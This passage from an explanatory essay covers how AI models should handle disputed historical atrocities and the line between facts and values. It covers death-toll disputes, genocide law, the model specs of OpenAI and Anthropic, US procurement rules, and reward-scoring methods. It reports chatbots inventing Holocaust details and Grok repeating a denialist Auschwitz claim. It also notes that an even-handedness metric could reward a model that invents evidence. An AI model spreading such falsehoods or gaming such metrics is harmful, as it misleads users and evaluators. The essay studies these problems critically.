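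The rest of the gap comes from the records. The Tokyo tribunal cited burials of more than 155,000 bodies. One charity, the Red Swastika Society, reported about 43,000 of these, and another, Chongshantang, reported about 112,000. Some historians distrust Chongshantang's figures because such a small organisation would have had to bury over 100,000 bodies in about a month. Leaving those figures out reduces the burial count by 72% without casting doubt on whether the massacre happened. Burial records can also overstate the number of people massacred, because they include soldiers who died in battle, or understate it, because they miss bodies that the Japanese threw into the Yangtze.

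Denying the massacre, however, requires explaining away evidence from every side, including Japan's. In 1984, an association of former Japanese army officers asked its members for testimony, expecting them to refute the stories of a massacre, but many described killings. The association published their accounts in its journal, along with an apology to the Chinese people. These veterans are especially credible because they had strong reasons to say the opposite, just as a rater's label is more credible when it goes against the rater's bias.

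In 1985, Masaaki Tanaka, a writer who called the Nanjing Massacre a fabrication, published the diary of the Japanese commander there. The researcher Yoshiaki Itakura compared it with the original and found about 900 differences, including changes that supported Tanaka's argument. Itakura objected to the alterations even though he himself believed that fewer than 20,000 people had died unlawfully, well below most historians' estimates.

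Honest estimates also change when new evidence appears. The figure before the court in Irving's case was 550,000 deaths at the Belzec death camp. In 2001, researchers published a January 1943 German radio message that British codebreakers had intercepted. It listed 434,508 arrivals at Belzec, and historians lowered their estimates. But it also listed about 1.27 million arrivals at four camps by the end of 1942, which made mass murder even harder to deny. *Past in the Making*, a book on historical revisionism, notes that people use "revisionism" for both legitimate reassessment and denial, and that the border between them is unstable. Belzec is an easy case because historians accepted the document and revised their estimates to fit it.

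When a user asks how many people died in the Nanjing Massacre, a model should give the historians' range, mention China's official figure and explain why the estimates differ. A developer shouldn't treat a rater who favours 40,000 as a denier, or one who favours 300,000 as a propagandist. The model shouldn't present either figure as undisputed, or "few or none" as a serious estimate.

### When does killing count as genocide?

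The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and a United Nations convention defined it in 1948 as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The acts are killing members of the group, seriously harming them, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within the group, and forcibly transferring its children to another group.

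The Genocide Convention's definition doesn't depend on how many people died or how cruelly. The Khmer Rouge, which ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of around 1.7 million people. In 2018, a court backed by the United Nations convicted two of its leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese minority. But most of the regime's victims belonged to the Khmer majority, and it killed many of them as political enemies. The convention doesn't cover political groups, and the court treated killings of this kind as crimes against humanity.

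Intent is usually the hardest part of genocide to prove, because leaders rarely write down that they want to destroy a people. Judges can infer it from a pattern of killing, but the International Court of Justice has required that no other explanation reasonably fit the pattern. In 2007, it found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, when they killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. It also found overwhelming evidence of mass killings elsewhere in Bosnia, but not enough proof that the killers there intended to destroy the group.

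Historians, courts and states can treat historical atrocities differently, as they have with the mass killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire and the Holodomor, a famine in Soviet Ukraine.

| | Armenians, from 1915 | Holodomor, 1932–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimates of deaths | 600,000 to 1.5 million | 3.5 to 5 million |
| Historians | Large majority call it genocide | Agree that Soviet policy caused mass death, but disagree about intent |
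| Courts | No ruling by an international court; Ottoman courts convicted organisers of massacres in 1919–20 | No ruling by an international court; a court in Kyiv found genocide in 2010 |
| States | More than 30 recognise a genocide; Turkey rejects the term | Around 30 recognise a genocide; Russia rejects the term |

Most historians reject the Turkish government's account, which describes the deportations of Armenians as a wartime security measure and attributes the deaths to disease, hunger and fighting on both sides. The Ottoman government also deported Armenians from towns far from the front, and in 1916 its forces massacred many who had survived the marches to the Syrian desert and could no longer threaten anyone.

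The evidence about intent in Ukraine is more mixed. Soviet officials seized grain from starving villages, and in January 1933 Stalin ordered them to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine in search of food. The government was also arresting Ukrainian intellectuals and officials, which suggests to some historians that Stalin wanted to break Ukraine as a nation. Others, such as R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, argue that he wanted grain for the cities and for export, and accepted mass death to get it. They point out that the government reduced its demands for grain several times. Famine also struck parts of Russia, and it killed a larger share of the population in Kazakhstan than in Ukraine.

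Counting the states that recognise each case as genocide would make the two look almost equally settled, although historians agree far more about one than the other. Governments can recognise or deny a genocide for reasons that have little to do with research, such as an alliance with Turkey or a war with Russia. The lack of an international ruling is also weak evidence that an atrocity was not genocide. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Nazi leaders of war crimes and crimes against humanity because genocide was not yet a separate crime, but the Holocaust is still recognised as a genocide.

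A model should therefore state that the killing of the Armenians was genocide, and mention Turkey's position if relevant. On the Holodomor, it should state as fact that Soviet policy caused the famine and explain that historians disagree about whether Stalin intended to destroy Ukrainians as a group. The word "genocide" also condemns as well as describes, so some people use it for any mass killing they consider monstrous. Lemkin's concept was broader than the convention's and included attacks on a nation's culture. If two raters disagree about the Holodomor because one uses Lemkin's concept and the other uses the convention's, the answer should specify which definition it applies.

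### Why the European Court treated two denials differently

In 2005, the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek told audiences in Switzerland that the Armenian genocide was "an international lie". He didn't dispute the massacres and deportations, but denied that they were genocide. A Swiss court convicted him of genocide denial. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction violated his freedom of expression (*Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Perinçek v. Switzerland*, 2015).

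The Court had previously accepted convictions for Holocaust denial. In 2013, a smaller panel of its judges had doubted that there was a general consensus on how to classify the killings of Armenians, but the Grand Chamber gave other reasons for treating Perinçek's case differently. In the full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, the majority wrote that punishing Holocaust denial is justified mainly because such denial always implies antisemitism and hostility to democracy, and is especially dangerous in countries that experienced Nazi rule, rather than because the Holocaust is a clearly established fact. Switzerland, by contrast, had no direct link with the events of 1915, and about 90 years had passed. The majority also found that Perinçek hadn't called for hatred, since he mainly blamed "imperialists".

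The vote was ten to seven. The seven dissenting judges called the Armenian genocide a clearly established historical fact. They objected that the majority's reasoning about geography would protect people in Europe who denied the genocide in Rwanda, and they asked whether Holocaust denial would become acceptable in another 20 or 30 years. They thought Perinçek had insulted Armenians by portraying them as the aggressors. Judge Angelika Nussberger voted with the majority but agreed with the dissenters that neither distance nor time should matter. She objected that Switzerland's law didn't specify which events it covered, whereas laws against Holocaust denial do.

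The dissenters' point about geography is strong, since an insult to the victims of a genocide can still do harm in another country. But even they wrote that the case wasn't about historical truth. The judges were deciding whether a state may punish a speaker, and a state can have good reasons not to punish false statements. A developer who trains a model to call the killings genocide punishes nobody, so the ruling gives no reason to treat whether they were genocide as an open question.

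### Can a law make an answer correct?

The first Swiss court to convict Perinçek relied on official recognitions, expert reports and textbooks, without testing the events of 1915 against the legal definition of genocide. An appeal court then treated the Swiss parliament's view as conclusive, but the country's highest court rejected that approach. The European Court of Human Rights complained that it couldn't tell whether the Swiss courts had punished Perinçek for disputing a legal classification or for disagreeing with prevailing opinion. A developer who marks an answer as wrong should be able to say whether it contradicts a legal classification or prevailing opinion.

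In 2001, France passed a one-sentence law recognising the Armenian genocide. In 2012, its parliament voted to make it a crime to deny genocides that French law recognises, but the Constitutional Council struck this down within weeks. The Council reasoned that the purpose of a law is to lay down rules, which a statement recognising a genocide doesn't do, and that parliament couldn't punish people for disputing its own classification of events.

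Laws cannot make historical claims true, because the same claim would then be true in one country and false in another. In the year Perinçek gave his speeches, Turkish prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk with insulting Turkishness because he had told a Swiss magazine that a million Armenians had been killed in Turkey. A court dropped the case in 2006. European laws on denial also differed when the Court ruled on Perinçek's case. Britain and Sweden had no law against denying historical events, Germany and Austria punished only the denial of Nazi crimes, Poland punished the denial of Nazi and communist crimes, and Hungary punished the denial of any genocide.

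A law settles what a state officially recognises, and a model should report that accurately. A court's ruling can be good evidence about an event if the judges tested the facts against a definition, as they did for Srebrenica. If a country's law bans a company from publishing a true answer, the company's model can respond that it is unable to discuss the subject there, which is better than giving a false answer.

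### Judgment and remembrance

People who accept the same facts about an atrocity can still judge it differently. Irving inflated the death toll from the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which made it easier to compare the raids with the Holocaust. A commission of historians concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people died, so a rater who believes that 200,000 died is wrong. But two raters who accept the commission's figure can disagree about whether the raids were justified as a way to shorten the war.

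They can also disagree about whether a government owes compensation to victims' grandchildren, or whether denial should be a crime. The United Nations Human Rights Committee considers laws that punish opinions about historical facts incompatible with freedom of expression, while supporters of such laws think protecting the victims' dignity matters more. A model can set out both views, but it doesn't have to do this for every moral question. OpenAI treats the wrongness of genocide as clear in its rules for its models.

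### What chatbots have said about atrocities

Early chatbots often invented details about the Holocaust. UNESCO's report *AI and the Holocaust* (2024) warned that ChatGPT had described a "Holocaust by drowning" that never took place, and that Google's Bard had made up quotations from witnesses. Companies have since replaced those models. Even inventions that portray victims sympathetically do harm, because deniers can use fake testimony to cast doubt on real testimony.

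In 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, made statements closer to denial. In May, it told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million without primary evidence. Such evidence exists, including the message about arrivals at Belzec and other camps. Grok later attributed this answer to an unauthorised change in its programming. In November, it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", according to The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*. Irving had used the same argument. The camp did fumigate clothes with Zyklon B, but Gray could see no reason why a fumigation room would need a spy-hole in its door. Grok later wrote that this was a mistake and cited evidence of the gassings, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors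 Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*.

Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and prosecutors in Paris added Grok's posts to an existing investigation of X that also covers sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse. Investigators searched X's French offices in February 2026, and Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over the case in May. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any trial. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for this step against Musk in late August. Grok's post was false, whatever the courts may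 eventually decide about who is responsible for it.

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested models more systematically. They collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions, and wrote a factual account and a documented revisionist account of each. They asked five models about every event in 11 ways, such as by posing a plain question or requesting a museum label or newspaper article. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. In a second test, the researchers explicitly asked for the revisionist version.

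| Model | Not closer to the facts, neutral request | Not closer to the facts, revisionist request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The high figures in the last column show that these models rarely refused or corrected the request, but the models might still answer accurately when a user sincerely asks what happened. The count includes answers that present an opposing view on request without saying which account is correct. A teacher might want such a text for students to practise refuting, but someone else could post it as propaganda. A model can help the teacher and make misuse harder by stating in the text itself that the claims are false.

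The neutral figures are also uncertain. For GPT-4.1-mini, the three judges' individual figures ranged from 8.3% to 28.2%. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, and seven countries supplied 84% of the events. Turkey wasn't among the countries covered, so the test doesn't include the Armenian genocide. Some failures were inventions rather than denial. One request asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957 without naming it, and one model described a dam burst that never happened instead of the explosion of a radioactive waste tank at Kyshtym.

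All five models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may do better. Grok-3-mini had the lowest rate on neutral requests, yet a Grok model wrote the post about Auschwitz. That model may have been a different version with different instructions, but even a usually accurate model can give one false answer that spreads widely. Developers should therefore test models on important historical questions individually, including in languages other than English, and not rely on an average across hundreds of events.

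## How do developers separate facts from values in their rules and training?

Before testing a model on Auschwitz or the Holodomor, a developer has to decide which answers count as correct and which questions should stay open. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, and the US government has set conditions for the models it buys. All three treat facts differently from values, but they also allow some questions of value to have a single answer. Training a model on such rules is harder than writing them, because a response usually contains both facts and values.

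### OpenAI's kinds of question

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains different default instructions for different kinds of question.

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support |
| Personal taste | What do you think of anchovy ice cream? | Chat casually and respect the user's taste |
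| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | Describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side |
| Fundamental human rights | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |

OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where a question has no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The model should simply answer yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It should also answer yes when asked whether misgendering one person would be okay to prevent a nuclear war.

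When a topic has several significant views, the model should give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. These two standards can conflict, as when half the public believes a medical myth with no evidence behind it. The instruction for factual questions resolves that case in favour of the evidence. It helps less with a mixed claim, such as that a pesticide is safe enough to use near schools, which doesn't fit any single row of the table.

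The factual parts of an answer shouldn't change with the way a user phrases an objective question. Llama didn't meet this standard in Cheon's tests, because it sounded more certain about the climate when the user expressed doubt. OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it can't determine how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging.

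Models should normally express doubt in everyday words and give percentages only when asked. On the origin of Covid-19, the answer would then be "probably from animals", without the experts' estimate. "Probably" is enough for most users, but it could mean 60% or 95%, which is too vague for some decisions.

The table comes from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The December 2025 update mainly added rules for teenage users. The August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Why did doctors hide that MMR causes autism?" Neither entry lists a change to the rules on objectivity, though both mention minor edits.

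### Anthropic's test of consensus

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* has no equivalent of OpenAI's table because the company generally prefers cultivating good judgment to setting strict rules. On political and social topics, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This applies one test to both facts and values, and the result depends heavily on whose consensus counts. If it means agreement among the public, every popular myth becomes an open question. Agreement among people with relevant expertise works as a test for facts, but it is unclear who would count as an expert on a moral question such as euthanasia.

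Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. A model that followed this instruction would keep stating that MMR does not cause autism after the CDC changed its page on autism. OpenAI's rule should lead to the same answer, since the studies provide the strongest scientific support, but a model could get it wrong by treating the CDC as one of OpenAI's "reliable sources".

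A model that is free to disagree with officials may trust its own reading of the evidence and reject good advice, since an agency is usually right about its own subject. To tell a well-founded official position from one that a politician has ordered, Claude would need something like Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus.

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. It also wants Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. The two instructions are compatible if Claude separates facts from values. For example, Claude can decline to give its opinion on compulsory vaccination, but it should say clearly that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism.

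Businesses that build products on these models can change some of the defaults. Anthropic lets them turn off balanced perspectives, for instance on a debate practice site, but they can't have Claude give false information that could deceive users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes both truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override. One example in the Model Spec is a company that tells its chatbot to claim not to know whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but its written rules for the model protect factual accuracy less firmly than Anthropic's do.

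### Moral questions with one answer

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic assumes that every value question must stay open. OpenAI wants its models to say that slavery is wrong, which is a value judgment, as plainly as they state the shape of the Earth. Anthropic's wording has a similar effect, since it gives Claude no general duty to represent several perspectives where a moral consensus exists.

Developers could justify training a model to say flatly that slavery is wrong in different ways. One justification is that if nearly everyone agrees once they know the facts, a flat answer overrides hardly anybody. But agreement is a poor guide to what is right. In 1800, many educated people defended slavery, and a model trained on the consensus among educated people then would have presented whether slavery is wrong as a matter of opinion.

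OpenAI's appeal to fundamental human rights doesn't depend on a vote, so a change in public opinion wouldn't change the answer about slavery. But someone still has to decide which rights are fundamental. Opponents of abortion think it violates a right to life, and supporters think banning it violates a woman's right to control her own body, so each side could ask for an answer as unqualified as the one OpenAI gives on slavery.

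Anthropic suggests treating ethics as an open subject of inquiry, like physics, rather than as a finished list of answers. On that view, a model could be very confident of some moral claims and unsure of others, whether or not people agree on them. OpenAI writes that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". That could mean that no correct answer exists, or only that people won't agree on what it is.

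A developer can train a model to call slavery wrong without settling whether that is a fact. But it should record the label as the company's moral commitment, not as a factual correction. Anyone who objects can then dispute the commitment, and staff won't mistake the label for evidence that other moral questions have known answers.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't directly restrict what companies offer the public. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) quotes the order's two principles from a later White House memo. Models must be truthful when users seek factual information or analysis, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor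 of ideological dogmas".

The order's examples include both a factual error and a moral judgment. An image generator made the factual error when it changed the race or sex of historical figures such as America's Founding Fathers. Another model made the moral judgment when it told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House, like OpenAI, evidently thinks that moral question has one right answer.

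The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. But such concepts can involve factual questions. For example, researchers can send employers invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and test whether typically Black names get fewer callbacks. A model that reports the results accurately isn't promoting an ideology, whichever side likes them. If it adds that companies should therefore adopt hiring quotas, it is making a value judgment that the results don't settle.

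The order is still in effect, though agencies now apply it using different wording. The White House budget office issued its memo in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised objections, which covered the "unbiased AI principles" and open-source models.

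The GSA issued its final clause on 28 September 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

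The Pentagon kept the original principles. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the Pentagon's October 2026 guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules. A company that refuses to correct a violation could lose its contract.

Both versions leave officials to decide which outputs are untruthful or ideological. Suppose an official judges answers against the CDC's page on autism. A flat denial of a link between MMR and autism would then seem to omit uncertainty, and the model's developer might add a false "some experts disagree" to keep the contract. The developer could reply that the GSA's clause also requires scientific inquiry, and that the studies support the flat denial. The result would depend on whether the official considered the studies or the page reliable information.

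### Scoring facts and values separately

A model may not always follow the rules its developer publishes. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, says he wouldn't claim Claude follows the company's constitution "100 percent of the time". Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data. OpenAI writes that no single method can teach all the behaviour it wants.

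Anthropic has trained Claude partly by rewarding answers that fit written descriptions of its character. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of these descriptions, including one in which Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This is a sensible aim for opinions about tax rates. But if the people who accept a true statement mostly support one party, a model could learn to state it vaguely to avoid sounding like them. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, but a single score for the whole answer can hide a loss of accuracy behind a gain in neutrality.

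A developer could avoid this by scoring factual and value claims separately:

1. Split each answer into claims, and divide mixed claims into a factual part and a value part.
2. Have specialists grade every factual claim against the evidence. For each claim, record the probability q that it is true and the confidence c that the answer conveys.
3. Correct the factual errors. Show raters the corrected answers along with the evidence, and ask which they prefer. Keep the whole spread of their choices instead of only the majority's choice.
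4. Turn the spread into a value score V, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and subtract a penalty for factual errors:

score = V − Σ w × (c − q)²

Here w is the importance of each factual claim. The penalty is zero when an answer conveys exactly the confidence that the evidence supports.

Suppose a user asks whether schools should require the MMR vaccine. Answer A claims that MMR causes autism and concludes that parents should decide. Answer B states that MMR doesn't cause autism and that requirements raise vaccination rates, and concludes that schools should require it. Six of ten raters prefer A. Ordinary training would score A 0.405 higher than B, rewarding its false claim along with the rest of the answer.

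Suppose the specialists put the probability that MMR causes autism at no more than 1%, use 1% in the calculation, and give the claim an importance of 5. A conveys certainty, so its penalty is 5 × (1 − 0.01)², or 4.90. The specialists are 90% sure that requirements raise vaccination rates and give that claim an importance of 1, so B's penalty is only about 0.01.

The developer then corrects A so that it denies the link with autism but still concludes that parents should decide. Two of the six raters who chose A did so only because of its claim about autism, and they switch to B. The corrected A now loses four to six, which puts it behind B by ln(6/4), or 0.405. The developer gives the original A the same value score because it reaches the same conclusion about parents.

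Finally, the developer adds answer C, which contains B's facts but sets out both views on requirements without choosing between them. Eight of the ten raters prefer C to B as an answer for a user whose values they don't know, so C's value score is ln(8/2), or 1.39.

| Answer | Value score | Factual penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: autism link, parents should decide | −0.41 | 4.90 | −5.31 |
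| A corrected: no link, parents should decide | −0.41 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| B: no link, schools should require it | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| C: no link, both views | 1.39 | 0.01 | 1.38 |

With these scores, the reward model predicts that the original A would beat B only about 0.5% of the time, down from 60%. The corrected A would still beat B about 40% of the time, so the procedure has penalised the myth but not the belief that parents should decide.

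The developer includes answer C because the last step of training magnifies small leads. If the developer offered only B and the corrected A, with β = 0.1 as in the antibiotics example, the model would give the corrected A only about 2% of the time, even though four in ten raters hold that view. Magnifying a lead does little harm when one answer describes both views fairly.

The procedure could also produce a plain answer that genocide is wrong, without a special rule. If 99 of 100 raters prefer that answer to one that presents two sides, it leads by ln 99, or about 4.6. But raters with monstrous values would produce the opposite result, which is a good reason to have a written rule as well.

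### Weak points in the procedure

The importance weights are value judgments too. If the developer gave the autism claim a weight of 0.05 instead of 5, the penalty would fall to 0.049 and the original A would score almost as well as its corrected version. A panel should therefore set the weights before seeing which answers they favour. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem also implies that pooling beliefs and values separately may sometimes produce a result that every rater dislikes.

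Grading claims one at a time also misses what an answer leaves out. An answer that lists fever, rash and seizures after MMR but never mentions measles could mislead a parent even if every claim in it is true. Specialists can reduce this problem by listing the facts a good answer needs and penalising answers that omit them.

Some evidence suggests that developers can train models to be more factually accurate. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues split models' answers into claims, estimated how many were true, and trained a small model to prefer the more accurate answers. The trained model's rate of factual errors was lower than that of Meta's Llama-2-chat model of the same size, by 58% in biographies and 40% in answers to medical questions. Both subjects suit the method because most of the claims are easy to check. The experiment didn't test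 whether the model kept a fair range of views on questions of value.

### What to ask the raters

Specialists who grade factual claims need different instructions from raters who judge value claims. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive instructions, which ask raters to apply one fixed standard, from descriptive ones, which invite raters' own views. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. One group applied detailed guidelines, another gave their personal opinions, and the third received only a short definition.

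Agreement was nearly 0.8 among raters with the detailed guidelines and about 0.2 among those who gave their opinions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters with the short definition agreed no better than those who gave opinions, and their labels are the hardest to use because a developer can't tell whether two people read the definition differently or applied their own standards.

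The higher agreement doesn't make the guidelines correct, as the strict definition of television violence showed. With fixed instructions, developers can recognise mistakes by checking whether a label follows the rule. Open instructions make the spread of opinion meaningful but give developers no grounds for calling any label wrong.

A prescriptive instruction for answer A's claim about autism might be: "Mark this claim as supported only if the attached studies support it, whatever your own opinion." A descriptive instruction for its conclusion might be: "How much do you agree that parents should decide? There is no right answer." Most preference datasets mix the two tasks by asking only which answer is better.

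### How often physicians agree

Even specialists sometimes disagree when they grade factual claims. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 conversations about health. The 262 physicians who helped create it wrote criteria for good answers to each conversation, including facts that an answer should contain, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. For some widely applicable criteria, at least two physicians judged whether an answer met them, and pairs of physicians agreed roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the category.

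This agreement is weaker than it sounds. Two physicians who each marked a random 70% of answers as meeting a criterion would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

Physicians rating an AI's answer can disagree even when the medical facts are settled, because some criteria concern whether the answer asks for enough missing information or expresses a suitable amount of doubt. Two physicians can also agree about the risk of a heart attack and still disagree about how strongly to urge someone with mild symptoms to go to hospital. One may worry more about missing an emergency, and the other about crowded wards and needless alarm.

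A developer would probably see more agreement by asking physicians about the risk and the advice separately. Their training gives their judgment more authority than lay raters' only on the risk. If physicians still disagree about a factual claim after seeing the same evidence, the developer can use their range of estimates for q, and the penalty will then apply to any answer that sounds too sure.

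### Measuring political slant

If users complain that a model trained this way now leans to one side, the training may have introduced a bias, or the users may dislike accurate answers. Researchers have measured slant in several ways, but most of these can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, then used them to score thousands of pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right. The models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. This lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

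Many of the statements were opinions, so the models' lean does not show that the facts favour the left. For example, one pair contrasted heavy government subsidies for health care with private markets. Truthfulness cannot settle that choice, so a lean on such a pair probably comes from something else, such as the wording or associations the model learned earlier. Some of the climate statements may include factual claims, so accuracy could explain part of the lean there, but the researchers would have had to separate factual pairs from value pairs to tell. Their models were also small and are now old, so the size of the lean is weak evidence about current models.

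In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a slant. Users perceived less slant when the researchers told models to be neutral.

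The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is good evidence of a real difference in tone or emphasis, since Democrats had no obvious motive to report a slant towards their own side. But perceived slant can't show whether an answer is accurate. Some of the Republicans in Pew's survey who didn't classify the statement about Barack Obama's birthplace as factual might call a model biased for making it. Neutral wording is a good remedy for slant on a question such as whether to raise taxes, but it would create false balance on Obama's birthplace.

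Anthropic's test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as a request to argue for each party's health policy. It has 1,350 such pairs. Another model checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused either request. In November 2025, Anthropic reported these scores for even-handedness:

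| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Companies have since released newer models. The comparison was also uneven, because Claude ran with instructions that described the behaviour under test, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of a sample. Human graders in a similar test agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The AI graders may share a bias, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate.

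The three criteria don't include accuracy. Suppose one request asks for an argument that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election and the other asks for an argument that it didn't. An honest model has far more evidence for the second, and a strict grader would mark it down for uneven responses. A model that invented evidence of fraud would score higher. If 5% of the pairs were like this, an honest model could score no more than 95%, while a dishonest one could reach 100%. That five-point gap is enough to account for the differences between the top four models.

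To detect bias on factual questions, a developer needs questions whose answers are already known. It could choose 100 with answers that people on the left tend to dislike and 100 that people on the right tend to dislike, then compare the errors. A model that gets all 200 right isn't biased about those facts, even if many users complain. If it makes 12 errors that favor the left and 4 that favor the right, that suggests it leans left, though a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

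This test counted against David Irving. It depends on fairly chosen questions and a sound answer key, so people from both sides should agree on the key before anyone sees the model's answers. Developers can then use paired requests to measure slant on questions of value, after removing every pair in which one side relies on a claim that the evidence has refuted.
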